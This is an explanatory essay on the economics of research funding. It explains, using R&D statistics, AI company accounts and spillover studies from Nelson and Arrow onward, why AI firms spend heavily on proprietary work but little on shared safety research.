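# Why companies fund their own AI research but give little to shared AI research

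## Research, development, donations and public goods

AI companies spend most of their research money on work whose results they can sell, such as stronger models, cheaper ways of running them, and products for particular trades. They spend far less on research that anyone may use, such as published work on how AI systems function internally or how to keep them from doing harm. Economists have studied the same imbalance in other industries since the 1950s, and they explain it by looking at who receives the value of a discovery.

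OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside safety researchers set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. That equals about two hours of OpenAI's costs in 2025. Its audited accounts for that year, which a journalist rather than a regulator made public, show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors.

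The comparison is cruder than it looks, though. The $34 billion covers the machines that answer customers' questions as well as the research, and one gift is only part of what a company gives. A better comparison requires definitions of research, gifts and "shared" knowledge.

### How official statistics divide research

The standard US figures on business research and development (R&D) come from an annual company survey run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the National Science Foundation, with the Census Bureau. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* sorts R&D into three types by aim. Basic research seeks new knowledge or understanding "without specific immediate commercial applications or uses". Applied research aims to solve a specific problem or meet a specific commercial objective.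 Development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience to produce new processes or improve existing products.

A team at an AI company is doing basic research if it studies why large neural networks work on examples that weren't in their training data, with no product in mind. A team looking for a way to stop a chatbot from inventing legal citations is doing applied research. Engineers are doing development when they then make that fix run cheaply enough to ship.

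American businesses spent nearly four fifths of their R&D money on development in 2023. The table compares their spending with that of all US organisations, including universities and government laboratories, using figures from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

| 2023 | Businesses, $ billion | Share | All US organisations, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 43 | 6% | 138 | 15% |
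| Applied research | 110 | 15% | 174 | 19% |
| Development | 568 | 79% | 625 | 67% |
| Total (rounded) | 722 | | 937 | |

Businesses carried out about 77% of the country's R&D but only about 31% of its basic research. Business R&D had grown to $765 billion by 2024, according to *Useful Stats*, a series from SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy.

None of this is new or peculiar to AI. Development took about two thirds of all American R&D in the 1950s as well. If anything, business has moved towards basic research. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* puts the share of US basic research that business funds at 35% in 2023, up from 21% in 2012, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%. Companies do pay for some basic research, but it makes up a small part of their R&D.

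It is not clear that public money is filling the gap. Gibson (2026), in *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*, reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that government R&D budgets fell 2.7% in real terms in 2025, the second consecutive annual fall, while the largest corporate spenders increased theirs. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, argues that market incentives steer private money to applied research and development because the path to a return is clearer there. AAU has an interest in this argument because its members rely partly on federal research grants, but the NCSES split fits the pattern it describes.

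In these statistics, companies classify their own spending and sometimes change how they classify it, which matters for AI. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. This lowered the national total noticeably, so NCSES warns against comparing 2023 too closely with earlier years.

"Basic" describes the aim of the research, not who can read the results. If a company discovers something fundamental about neural networks and keeps it in an internal memo, the spending still counts as basic research. The $43 billion therefore doesn't measure what business contributes to common knowledge. Conversely, companies make some applied work public, such as a tool for detecting dangerous requests.

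### Data centres are mostly not R&D

Press reports about AI spending often combine capital spending and R&D expense, which accountants record separately. Capital spending buys assets that last more than a year, such as land, buildings and chips. R&D expense is the yearly cost of doing research, such as salaries, materials and rented computers. For long-lived research equipment, NCSES counts only depreciation as R&D expense, which is the part of the purchase price that the company writes off each year.

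Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, expects them to last five years, and uses half of them for research. It records $10 billion of capital spending at once, but its R&D expense rises by $1 billion a year for five years. The other half of the chips serves customers, so their cost never appears under R&D.

Companies that performed or funded R&D in the United States spent $910 billion on capital in 2023, but only $38 billion of it, or 4%, went on assets for domestic R&D. That was before the largest AI building programmes, and the share may well be higher now for companies that train their own models. But the hundreds of billions reported for data centres are still mainly spent on capacity to sell.

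A company that rents machines by the hour books the cost as it uses them, so a training run on rented chips quickly becomes an expense. A promise to rent more machines later is not yet an expense. By late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those obligations stretch over the next two decades, so it would be a mistake to compare the total with one year's gifts to researchers.

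### What the AI companies spend

Until recently, outsiders had to guess at the accounts of specialist AI companies. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. For the first half of 2026, the company reported revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The trade magazine R&D World put Anthropic's R&D spending for those six months at $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent on their continuing research.

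Anthropic's computing and R&D figures overlap, so adding them together counts some spending twice. The company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.286 billion, which means its total operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Computing and R&D add up to $18.7 billion, so at least $1.7 billion must be counted in both figures, presumably for computers that researchers used. The true overlap is probably a good deal larger, because the company has other costs too.

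The R&D figure equals about 60% of revenue, which is unusually high. NCSES found that American companies with any R&D spent 5.1% of their domestic sales on it in 2023. Software publishers spent 14.6%, drug makers 17.8% and semiconductor firms 25.8%. Definitions differ somewhat between the survey and company accounts, but not by enough to explain the gap. So a general reluctance to pay for research doesn't explain the small sums for shared research.

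Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a profile by Sacra, a private-company research firm. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives $433 million for all of 2023. Auditors have not yet signed off the 2026 third-quarter accounts, and the bill includes the cost of serving customers.

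Anthropic's filing reports a first-half net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge rather than money spent on research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares.

The big listed companies spend more in absolute terms. According to a press release on PRLog (2025), Alphabet, Google's parent, spent over $49 billion on R&D in 2024, Meta spent $43 billion, and Microsoft and Apple spent over $31 billion each. These totals include phones, headsets, maps and other products, so they are only an upper limit on AI research spending. NSF's survey-based figure for AI R&D is much lower, at $37 billion across all US businesses with more than ten employees, but it covers 2022. Anthropic alone spent about a quarter of that amount on R&D in six months of 2026.

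### What counts as a corporate donation

Here, a corporate donation means money, computing credits or model access that a company gives to outside researchers without buying a product or owning the result. The company can't enforce a claim to anything in return, except perhaps an account of how the gift was used. If a university laboratory takes $1 million and owes only a report on how it spent the money, the company has made a donation. If the contract also gives the company first rights to an invention or a say over publication, the money is a purchase, known as sponsored research. A gift made to win gratitude or good publicity is still a donation.

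Gifts in kind are harder to value than cash. A company that hands out $1 million of credits for its own model gives up only the cost of running the machines and any sales to researchers who would otherwise have paid, which can total well under $1 million. The credits may also be worth less than $1 million to a laboratory that needed to hire somebody. Access to a model's internal workings, however, can be worth more to a researcher than cash, because it may not be for sale. Adding cash and credits into a single total of "support for research" therefore combines amounts that neither the giver nor the receiver would treat as equal.

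Donations associated with a company may also come from someone else. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that holds a stake in OpenAI, makes grants from its own wealth, so they take nothing from the company's research budget. Neither do donations by founders and employees of their own shares. These donations may be possible only because the company succeeded, but they are weak evidence of what the company itself has reason to fund.

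Matching programmes combine personal and corporate giving, because an employee's gift triggers one from the employer. Anthropic's programme is large enough to complicate the claim that companies give little. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the programme, nearly 12% of its revenue of just under $17 billion. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit.

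It is unclear how much of the $2.0 billion will reach AI researchers. The people whose gifts the programme matches choose the recipients, and the charge looks the same in the accounts whether a recipient studies neural networks or distributes mosquito nets. The sum is good evidence that an AI company can give on a large scale, but poor evidence of support for shared AI research, and it would be wrong to count it as such support.

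### Public, club and private goods

Economists sort goods by two tests. Does one person's use leave less for others? And can the owner keep out people who don't pay?

An hour on an AI chip is a private good. While one team trains a model on the chip, another team cannot use that capacity, and the owner can easily exclude anyone without an account. A published method for detecting deception in a language model is a public good. Any number of laboratories can use it without leaving less for others, and once the paper is on the internet, nobody can practically stop them. A club good falls between the two, because many can use it at once but the owner can exclude outsiders. An example is a private collection of known attacks on AI models, shared among a handful of companies that pay to maintain it.

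Knowledge is always non-rival, because one person's use of a theorem leaves no less of it for others. Whether people can be excluded from it depends largely on what its owner decides to do. An interpretability result (a finding about what happens inside a model) is a club good while a company keeps it on an internal server, and becomes a public good once the company publishes it. Even secret research produces some spillovers, meaning value that reaches others without payment, because employees change jobs and rivals study finished products.

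Safety research can produce both knowledge, which a company may keep to itself, and a lower risk of harm, which may be a public good even when the knowledge is private. If a company secretly fixes a flaw that would have let criminals use its model to attack hospitals, patients who have never heard of the company are safer, but it cannot charge them for the protection.

### What "underfunded" means

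Research is underfunded, in the economic sense, when spending another dollar on it would bring more than a dollar of benefit to everyone combined. The gap between $7.5 million and $34 billion doesn't establish that shared research is underfunded. Researchers may have few good ideas to spend money on, or a small budget may already pay for nearly everything worth having.

The words "everyone together" carry the weight. Let *R* be the amount spent on a piece of shared research, and let *b*ᵢ(*R*) be the benefit, in dollars, to party *i* out of *n* parties. Because all of them can use the result at once, their benefits add up, and the best level of spending *R*\* satisfies

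$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i'(R^*) = 1$$

where each term is what one party gains from the next dollar. A company that thinks only of its own return stops much earlier, at the point where its own term has fallen to 1.

Suppose ten identical companies would each gain 20/*R* dollars from one more dollar spent on a safety method that has already received *R* million dollars. A company paying alone would stop at $20 million, where one more dollar returns exactly one dollar to it. That dollar would also be worth $9 in total to the other nine companies. Counting the benefit to all ten, spending should continue until 200/*R* equals 1, which happens at $200 million. The lone company has acted sensibly in its own interest but left nine tenths of the worthwhile spending undone. If the public also benefits, the right amount is higher still.

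In practice, nobody observes these benefit curves. R&D statistics and company accounts record what research costs, but not its benefits to rivals, customers and bystanders. Anyone claiming that some kind of AI research is underfunded therefore has to argue from who gets its value, with the spending figures as background.

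## Why the value of knowledge leaks to others

Economists who think companies underfund basic research mostly rely on an argument that Richard Nelson made in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow extended in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). They concluded that profit-seeking companies will spend too little on research, especially basic research, because much of the value of a discovery goes to people who didn't pay for it.

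### Why knowledge is hard to sell

A discovery that took years to make can sometimes be explained in a minute. Letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so Arrow reasoned that everybody who can use it should have it free. But if discoveries were free, nobody would earn anything by making them. If the owner charges for the knowledge, any buyer can resell copies. The owner can instead keep it in-house, but even secret research leaks to some extent.

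Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to halve the cost of training a language model and offers it to an AI company for $50 million. The company wants to know how the method works before it pays. If the laboratory explains, the company no longer needs to buy the method. If the laboratory refuses, the company has to guess its value from how similar offers turned out, and will bid too little for an unusually good method. Arrow saw that secure property rights would remove this problem, because the laboratory could then explain its method without losing control of it, but he doubted that any law could fully secure such rights over information.

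As Nelson stressed, the results of basic research are also often useful in industries where the company does no business. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) gives the example of the laser, which engineers later used in printers, fibre-optic cables, bar-code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players. A printer company that had paid for the original physics would have earned nothing from eye surgery unless it had foreseen that use, patented it and found a surgical firm to license it.

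The people who use a research finding are often other researchers. Arrow imagined someone testing a metal and finding that it resists great heat. Anyone who builds a furnace from the metal uses that finding and could in principle pay for it. But a second inventor may read the result, test chemically related metals and find a better one. That inventor has also used the first finding, and so has everyone who benefits from the second. No patent office could trace all these uses and set a price for each. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are mainly useful for doing more research.

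The returns are also late and hard to predict. Nelson gave the example of a discovery by Louis Pasteur that nobody could have planned for. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera, and they fell ill but recovered. Not wanting to waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then changed the direction of his research to find out why.

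Companies cannot easily insure themselves against failed research, because researchers with insurance would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread its money over many projects so the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow thought this only a partial remedy.

Delay and risk make a company spend too little, from the public's point of view, only if the company is more impatient than the public or less able to bear a loss. The public also has to wait for the result and may get nothing. Such a difference is plausible for a firm that must show its investors results within two years, but less so for a very large company with many projects. Value leaks to others even when a company is patient and can bear losses, so the leak is the main reason to think companies spend too little.

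### When a company will pay

A company that cares only about profit funds a project if

$$s \times V > C$$

where *V* is the project's expected value to everyone, *s* is the share of that value that the company can keep, and *C* is the cost. Economists call *s* the project's appropriability. Both *V* and *C* are in today's money, so they already allow for delay and the chance of failure.

| | Development project | Basic research project |
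|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 100 |
| Value to everyone | 150 | 400 |
| Share the company keeps | 90% | 20% |
| Return to the company | 135 | 80 |
| Company's decision | Fund | Do not fund |
| Gain to everyone, after cost | 50 | 300 |

The company turns down the basic project, which would do six times as much good, because it would keep less than the quarter of the value it needs to break even. It has judged the science correctly, and a better manager would make the same choice.

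A company can keep more of the value by hiding the result. Suppose secrecy raises the company's share to 70% but cuts the total value to 150, because nobody else can build on the discovery. The company now gets 105 and funds the project, but 250 of the possible 400 is lost. Arrow regarded it as unavoidable in a market economy that the better a company is at collecting the value of its research, the less everyone else uses that research.

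### Why products are easier to protect than principles

Companies mainly raise their share of an invention's value by patenting the invention, keeping it secret, selling it before rivals catch up, or combining it with things that rivals lack, such as factories, a sales force or many existing customers. Economists call these things complementary assets.

Patents, secrecy and a head start over rivals protect products better than general principles. A patent office can define a new valve fairly precisely and tell whether a rival has copied it. A principle is harder to protect this way because people can apply it in thousands of ways that look nothing like the original. Secrecy can protect a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps, but an employee can reveal a principle in one sentence. Copying a finished product takes time even when a rival knows exactly what to copy, so the first seller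 has a period without competition. A company that discovers a principle may not benefit from that delay, because it may not have anything to sell yet.

Complementary assets help only where the discovery fits the business. In the 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center was one of the most inventive corporate laboratories in America, but many of its ideas ended up at Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) reports that Xerox still recovered its investment, largely through work close to its main business, such as the laser printer.

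Knowledge also leaks through publication. Arora and colleagues point out that corporate researchers usually disclose their findings in journals, while patents or secrecy protect the products that follow. They matched about 800,000 scientific publications by American listed companies between 1980 and 2015 with the patents that cited them. Over that period, citations by rivals grew faster than citations by the companies themselves. Investors valued a company's science more highly when its own patents cited it and less when rivals' patents did. Companies also published less when rivals' patents cited their science. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and their final sample of 3,807 firms covers only manufacturing, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies notice the leak and respond to it.

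In 1959, Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admitted that he had been wrong, because courts had allowed patents on much that he would have called science. He didn't welcome the change. One of his examples is a patent from research at Johns Hopkins University, which covered an antibody that recognises stem cells and any other antibodies that could do the same job. One company licensed the patent exclusively. A different company was first to develop a workable process for isolating the cells, but it lost an infringement case and in effect closed down. Stronger patents can therefore let their holders capture more of the value of basic research, but they do so by restricting later researchers.

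Even a perfect patent wouldn't let inventors capture all the value of their inventions. Suppose competing firms make a part for $10 and sell it at that price. An inventor who cuts the cost to $8 can charge a $2 royalty, leave the price unchanged and keep the whole saving. An inventor who cuts the cost to $1 may earn most by charging a $7 royalty, which lowers the price to $8 so that more people buy. Customers then save $2 on every part without paying the inventor for that saving. Arrow proved the general version of this result and tentatively concluded that there is a bias against major inventions.

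### Measuring the leak

A company's research affects other companies in two opposite ways. It gives useful knowledge to firms that work on similar technology, and it takes customers from firms that sell similar products. A study that measures only their combined effect can find no effect on other firms even when both are large.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated technology spillovers from product market rivalry by using patents to measure how close American companies were in technology and sales to measure how close they were in the market. Their 2010 draft illustrates the difference with IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which worked with similar technologies but did not all sell the same products.

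For technology, the closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

$$\text{TECH}_{ij} = \frac{T_i \cdot T_j}{\lVert T_i \rVert \, \lVert T_j \rVert}$$

where *T*ᵢ is a list of the shares of firm *i*'s patents that fall into each technology class. The measure equals 1 if both firms spread their patents over the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. Adding up every other firm's accumulated R&D, weighted by closeness, gives the pool of research that firm *i* might learn from. The same sum with shares of sales by industry gives the pool of research by its rivals.

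The economists then looked at what happened to a firm as each pool grew. A boom in mobile phones, for example, could raise everyone's research and sales at once. To rule out such explanations, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

Bloom and colleagues found that the knowledge other companies gained from a firm's research was clearly worth more than the customers they lost to it. The return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid. The gap was smaller for small firms, which tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use their findings. Leading AI companies all work on much the same technology, so more firms can use each one's findings, but the study's data end in 2001 and don't measure how large these spillovers are.

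Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* with 1,985 firms instead of 705 and data up to 2015. They calculated the two returns as follows:

$$\text{private} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6\%$$

$$\text{social} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7\%$$

The typical firm's yearly output was 2.345 times its accumulated R&D. A 1% rise in that R&D raised the firm's output by 0.015%, while a 1% rise in the pool of related research at other companies raised it by 0.231%. The private return also includes a term of 0.043 for sales the firm wins from its rivals. The social return leaves this term out because the rivals lose what the firm gains.

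So another dollar of R&D added about 58 cents a year to the economy's output and about 14 cents to the output of the company that spent it. The earlier study's figures were 55.0 cents and 20.7 cents. About 10 of the 14 cents came from taking business from rivals, so the company's share of the new value was even smaller than 14 cents out of 58.

The ratio is rough because the calculation treats all firms as alike in size and in their links to one another, and because Lucking and colleagues assumed how much of the rivals' loss came from lost output and how much from lower prices. It seems stable, though, since they estimate that both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

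Neither study separates basic from applied research, the distinction that Nelson and Arrow cared about most. Akcigit and colleagues could separate them in French data from 2000 to 2006, because a government survey had asked firms to report the two separately. They relied on Nelson's remark that firms which support basic research have "fingers in many pies". If a basic discovery can turn out to be useful in any industry, a company in many industries should collect more of its value and therefore do more basic research. French firms followed this pattern, and the economists used its strength to work out how much value was spreading across industries.

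In the French data, companies failed to take account of 68% of the value that basic research had for other industries, because they were active in few industries themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2013) divided the economy into ten broad industries and found that the average firm was active in two of them. Nearly 44% of firms were active in only one.

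Their other main result is that companies in their model did too little basic research and too much applied research, although the total was not far below the ideal amount. The best policy they found would pay 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. A single subsidy for both did much less good because it put more money into applied work, which companies were already overdoing. Companies might relabel applied work as basic to get the higher rate, but the gains remained as long as they misreported less than about half of it.

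These results come from a model of the whole economy, so they depend more on its assumptions than the American estimates do. They also conflict with Lucking and colleagues, who read their own figures as evidence of substantial underinvestment in R&D as a whole. The conflict may be partly because an average over all R&D hides the difference between the two kinds. The French result is more relevant to AI, because a company can spend billions on research, perhaps even too much, and still spend too little on the kind that others could use.

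### When rivalry leads to too much research

Companies can spend more on research than is useful overall when it lets them take sales from each other. In the funding rule, the company's share *s* can then exceed 100%. Suppose a project costs 100 and brings the company 60 in new value, plus 70 in existing profit taken from rivals. The company receives 130 and goes ahead, though everyone together is 40 worse off. If the rivals respond with similar projects, all the companies may end up with the customers they started with. Lucking and colleagues call this possibility an arms race and say it could overturn the usual belief that companies do too little R&D.

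The American studies were designed to compare the harm from business stealing with the benefit to other firms' productivity. They found both, but the benefit was larger. This result is an average over all kinds of R&D and many industries, so companies may still overspend in particular markets. The French results suggest that this happens in applied research. The business-stealing objection therefore has some force against a general subsidy for corporate R&D, but much less against the claim that companies neglect basic research, because it is hard to take customers from rivals with a principle they can also read about and use.

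Patent races can waste money in a different way. If a discovery is worth 200 to whoever patents it first and nothing to anyone else, and entering the race costs 30, six laboratories with equal chances would each expect to win about 33. All six therefore enter, spending 180 in total. If two laboratories would have found the answer almost as soon, the other four have wasted 120.

Some of that duplication is useful, however. Arrow noted that nobody knows at the start which line of research will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the poor ones as results come in. This works only if laboratories can see each other's results, and competitors in a race have a strong incentive to hide them. Several companies then pay for the same failed research. Companies also race only for a prize that the winner can keep, so races draw money towards patentable products and away from findings that nobody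 can own.

Economists disagree about how much research is wasteful duplication, so Lucking and colleagues left duplication out when they compared their results with models of economic growth. Races between AI developers may well involve a good deal of duplication, apart from their effect on safety.

### Kealey's case against government funding

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, accepts that knowledge leaks but denies that governments should therefore fund research. In an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, he argues that companies fund pure science generously and that government funding displaces theirs. He cites economist Edwin Mansfield's study of 16 large oil and chemical companies in the 1960s, all of which invested in basic science. The more they invested, the faster their productivity grew. Zvi Griliches, another economist, found that among 911 large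 American companies, those that did basic research performed consistently better than those that neglected it.

Nelson's 1959 paper gave part of the answer. A company stops spending on research once another dollar no longer pays for itself, even if that dollar would still benefit others. So if companies do some basic research, that is a reason to think there should be more of it. Nelson conceded that this argument is not conclusive, since a project in a public laboratory may be quite different from one in a company. The correlation between basic research and company success is also ambiguous, because successful companies can better afford basic research.

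Kealey also argues that only working scientists can understand and use other people's science, so a company that wants to benefit from its rivals' discoveries has to employ scientists and let them do research. He cites figures for the ten largest Japanese drug companies, each of which earned an average of 19% a year on its own R&D and the equivalent of 33% on the R&D of the other nine.

This gives companies a reason to pay for some basic research, but not for enough of it. A company will employ the scientists it needs to follow the field, but it has no reason to add further research that would mainly help the other nine. The Japanese figures also match what Nelson and Arrow would have predicted, with more of the value going to competitors than to the company that paid.

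Kealey notes that the United States overtook Britain as the richest country around 1890 without government funding of science, and that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1820. The large public research budgets that followed the Second World War didn't change that rate. But growth might have slowed without that money. Lucking and colleagues point out that the number of American researchers has risen greatly while productivity growth has not. In the models they use to explain this, new ideas become harder to find, so growth would have slowed much more if research effort had stayed the same.

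Akcigit and colleagues found that, in their model, public research increased private research rather than displacing it, because it made private research more productive. They estimate that cuts in public research funding explain about half of the decline in American research productivity over three decades. That estimate warrants caution because it applies a model estimated on French firms to the United States.

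Kealey also argues that academic science matters little to industry. He cites Mansfield's survey of 76 American firms, in which only about 3% of sales came from innovations that would have been substantially delayed without recent academic research, and concludes that companies' own R&D produced the other 97%. That doesn't follow, because the 3% leaves out older science that every engineer now learns as a student, however much the products depend on it. The average also hides large differences between industries. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, found that drug companies depended most on academic research and oil companies least.

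The Cato Institute (2020) adds that war, not economic theory, brought governments into research. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, called for peacetime funding in 1945 because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited. This history may be right, and Nelson himself came to think that market failure is a poor explanation of why universities do research. But the reason governments began funding research is little help in judging whether the funding is worth having now.

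Nelson reviewed Kealey's book in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1997. He agreed with some of it, including the claim that most government attempts to create particular commercial technologies had been expensive failures. But he thought it odd that Kealey, a biochemist, overlooked medicine, where companies develop nearly all new drugs and rely heavily on publicly funded science to do it.

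Nelson also thought business support for basic research was "limited and fragile". Large American electronics companies funded a good deal of it while they dominated their markets so thoroughly that few competitors could use the findings that leaked out. Once foreign rivals could use those findings too, the companies cut or abandoned their basic research.

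## Why some firms pay for basic research anyway

Companies do some basic research even though much of its value goes to others. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg offered several explanations in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), and economists have since tested some of them.

### Rosenberg's answers

Rosenberg treated basic research as a very long-term investment, according to AcaWiki's summary of his paper. Established companies that can plan far ahead are therefore more likely to fund it.

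One reward for these firms is a head start over rivals, called first-mover advantage. Suppose a company discovers a principle, spends 18 months building a product on it, and publishes the science on the day it starts selling. Rivals can read everything, but they begin 18 months behind. That lead may repay the cost of the research if customers are slow to change suppliers, but not if rivals can copy the product in a few weeks.

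Historical evidence gives this answer some support. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) studied 466 American firms that were patenting between the world wars. The firms that invested in science were large and had few competitors who could copy them. They also relied on fields in which American universities lagged behind Europe's, so rivals couldn't easily get the same knowledge from a nearby university. These firms produced more valuable patents and had higher stock market valuations, though the study could not show that the science caused either.

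Some companies pay for basic research without meaning to. General Electric's light bulbs used to blacken on the inside, and the company had run out of things to try. Its chemist Irving Langmuir found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament, and he made fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry while working this out. He remedied the blackening by filling the bulb with an inert gas instead of trying to improve the vacuum. Rosenberg collected cases of this kind, some of which led to Nobel Prizes. He also noted that scientists have their own aims and may pursue a basic question inside an applied project. In such cases the company never weighs the value of the basic discovery against its cost, because it budgeted only for the applied project.

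Rosenberg gives two other reasons for companies to fund basic research. A company may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Basic research can also show a government that a company is competent when the government is the only buyer, as with some military equipment.

### Absorptive capacity

Firms need more than access to journals to keep up with other people's research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They started from the psychology of learning, which suggests that people most easily learn things related to what they already know. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

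A firm can use a new paper only if someone on staff notices that it matters and enough colleagues understand the subject to act on it. Firms build most of this expertise by doing their own research. A firm that stops may not notice what it is missing, because it needs some expertise to judge the value of having more.

Cohen and Levinthal had put this idea into a model of research spending in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). In simplified form, the useful knowledge *K*ᵢ of firm *i* is

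$$K_i = M_i + a(M_i)\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

where *M*ᵢ is the firm's own research, θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, and *T* is the knowledge available from universities and government laboratories. The term *a*(*M*ᵢ) is absorptive capacity, the fraction of all this outside knowledge that the firm can use. It rises with the firm's own research. Another dollar of research therefore produces new knowledge and also lets the firm use more of what others have found. The second benefit grows with the amount of outside knowledge, so a larger leak from rivals can be a reason to do more research.

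Suppose a project would produce 10 units of new knowledge and raise a firm's absorptive capacity, the share of outside knowledge it can use, from 10% to 20%. The firm needs to gain 15 units to justify the cost. If 20 units of outside knowledge are available, the firm gains 12 units, 10 from the project itself and 2 from outside, so it turns the project down. If 200 units are available, the same project brings 30 units, and the firm funds it.

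But the firm's own findings also leak to rivals. If rivals' use of them costs the firm the equivalent of 8 units, it is left with 22 and still goes ahead. If the rivals sell nearly the same product and the cost is 18, it is left with 12 and does not go ahead. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that leaks are most likely to encourage research where learning is difficult and a rival's progress does little damage to the firm's profits.

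A firm has difficulty learning from outside research when the field moves quickly, when each finding builds on earlier ones, and when the researchers aren't thinking about the firm's needs. University scientists often work without a company's needs in mind, so a company that wants to use their research has a particular reason to employ people who do similar work.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units in 318 American firms, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which research managers rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. As the model predicted, the ease of learning affected how strongly leaks and outside science influenced R&D spending. But the economists had to infer the ease of learning indirectly, for example by assuming that basic sciences are harder to apply than engineering fields. They also measured all R&D together, so the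 test supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much basic research it explains.

Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015) that even where leaks raise research spending, the total can still be too low, because the increase is only in comparison with spending without leaks.

### Reasons to publish

Absorptive capacity explains why a company would do research, but not why it would publish the results, since it could read every paper in its field without publishing any. Companies publish partly because their researchers hear about new work earlier, and in more detail, when they have something to offer in return. Scientists also like to publish, and will accept lower pay to do it.

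In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) measured how much less employers offer scientists when they allow them to publish. He compared job offers made to the same biologist, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which distorts comparisons between people. His 1999 working version covers 66 biologists with 166 offers between them. Employers who allowed publication offered about 25% less pay than those who did not. In a simple comparison across people, the difference almost vanished.

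The average salary on offer was a little over $60,000, so permission to publish was worth very roughly $15,000 a year. More than 90% of the jobs allowed publication, so at most a dozen or so of the 123 offers in the salary analysis forbade it, too few to make the exact figure reliable. But other measures also suggest a trade-off between pay and scientific freedom. Only 16 of 53 biologists ranked their best-paid offer highest for freedom to choose projects.

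A company can also gain from free knowledge that makes people want more of what it sells. Suppose a chip maker finds a way to make neural networks easier to train. If it publishes the method, more companies will train networks and buy chips to do it, including companies that would never have paid for the method. Economists call two products complements when demand for one raises demand for the other. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, for free in 2015, and developers who learned it could rent Google's computers to run it. Meta began giving away its Llama language models in 2023. Because it earns most of its money from advertising, it had much less to lose than a company that charges for access to a model. A company can lose this motive when it starts selling what it used to give away.

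### The decline of corporate science since the 1980s

These motives did not keep large American companies in science. AT&T's Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, employed 15,000 people in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. The share was about 21% in 2023, according to NCSES figures, so it seems to have stopped falling without recovering.

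Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi had earlier searched scientific journals for this decline. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015) matched 312,000 papers to 1,014 listed American firms and compared the firms' publications with their patents.

| | 1980 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D-performing firms that published that year | 30% | about 10% |
| Share that patented that year | 20% | just under 30% |
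| Rise in market value associated with 1% more publications | 0.074% | 0.02% |
| Rise in market value associated with 1% more patents | 0.066% | 0.182% |

The first two rows cover a wider group of listed firms and partly reflect new companies that never did any science. But the number of papers per dollar of R&D also fell within individual firms, by 66% of the sample average. Buyers of companies behaved like investors: in 29,752 acquisitions, a target's publications raised its price in the earlier years and made no difference in the later ones.

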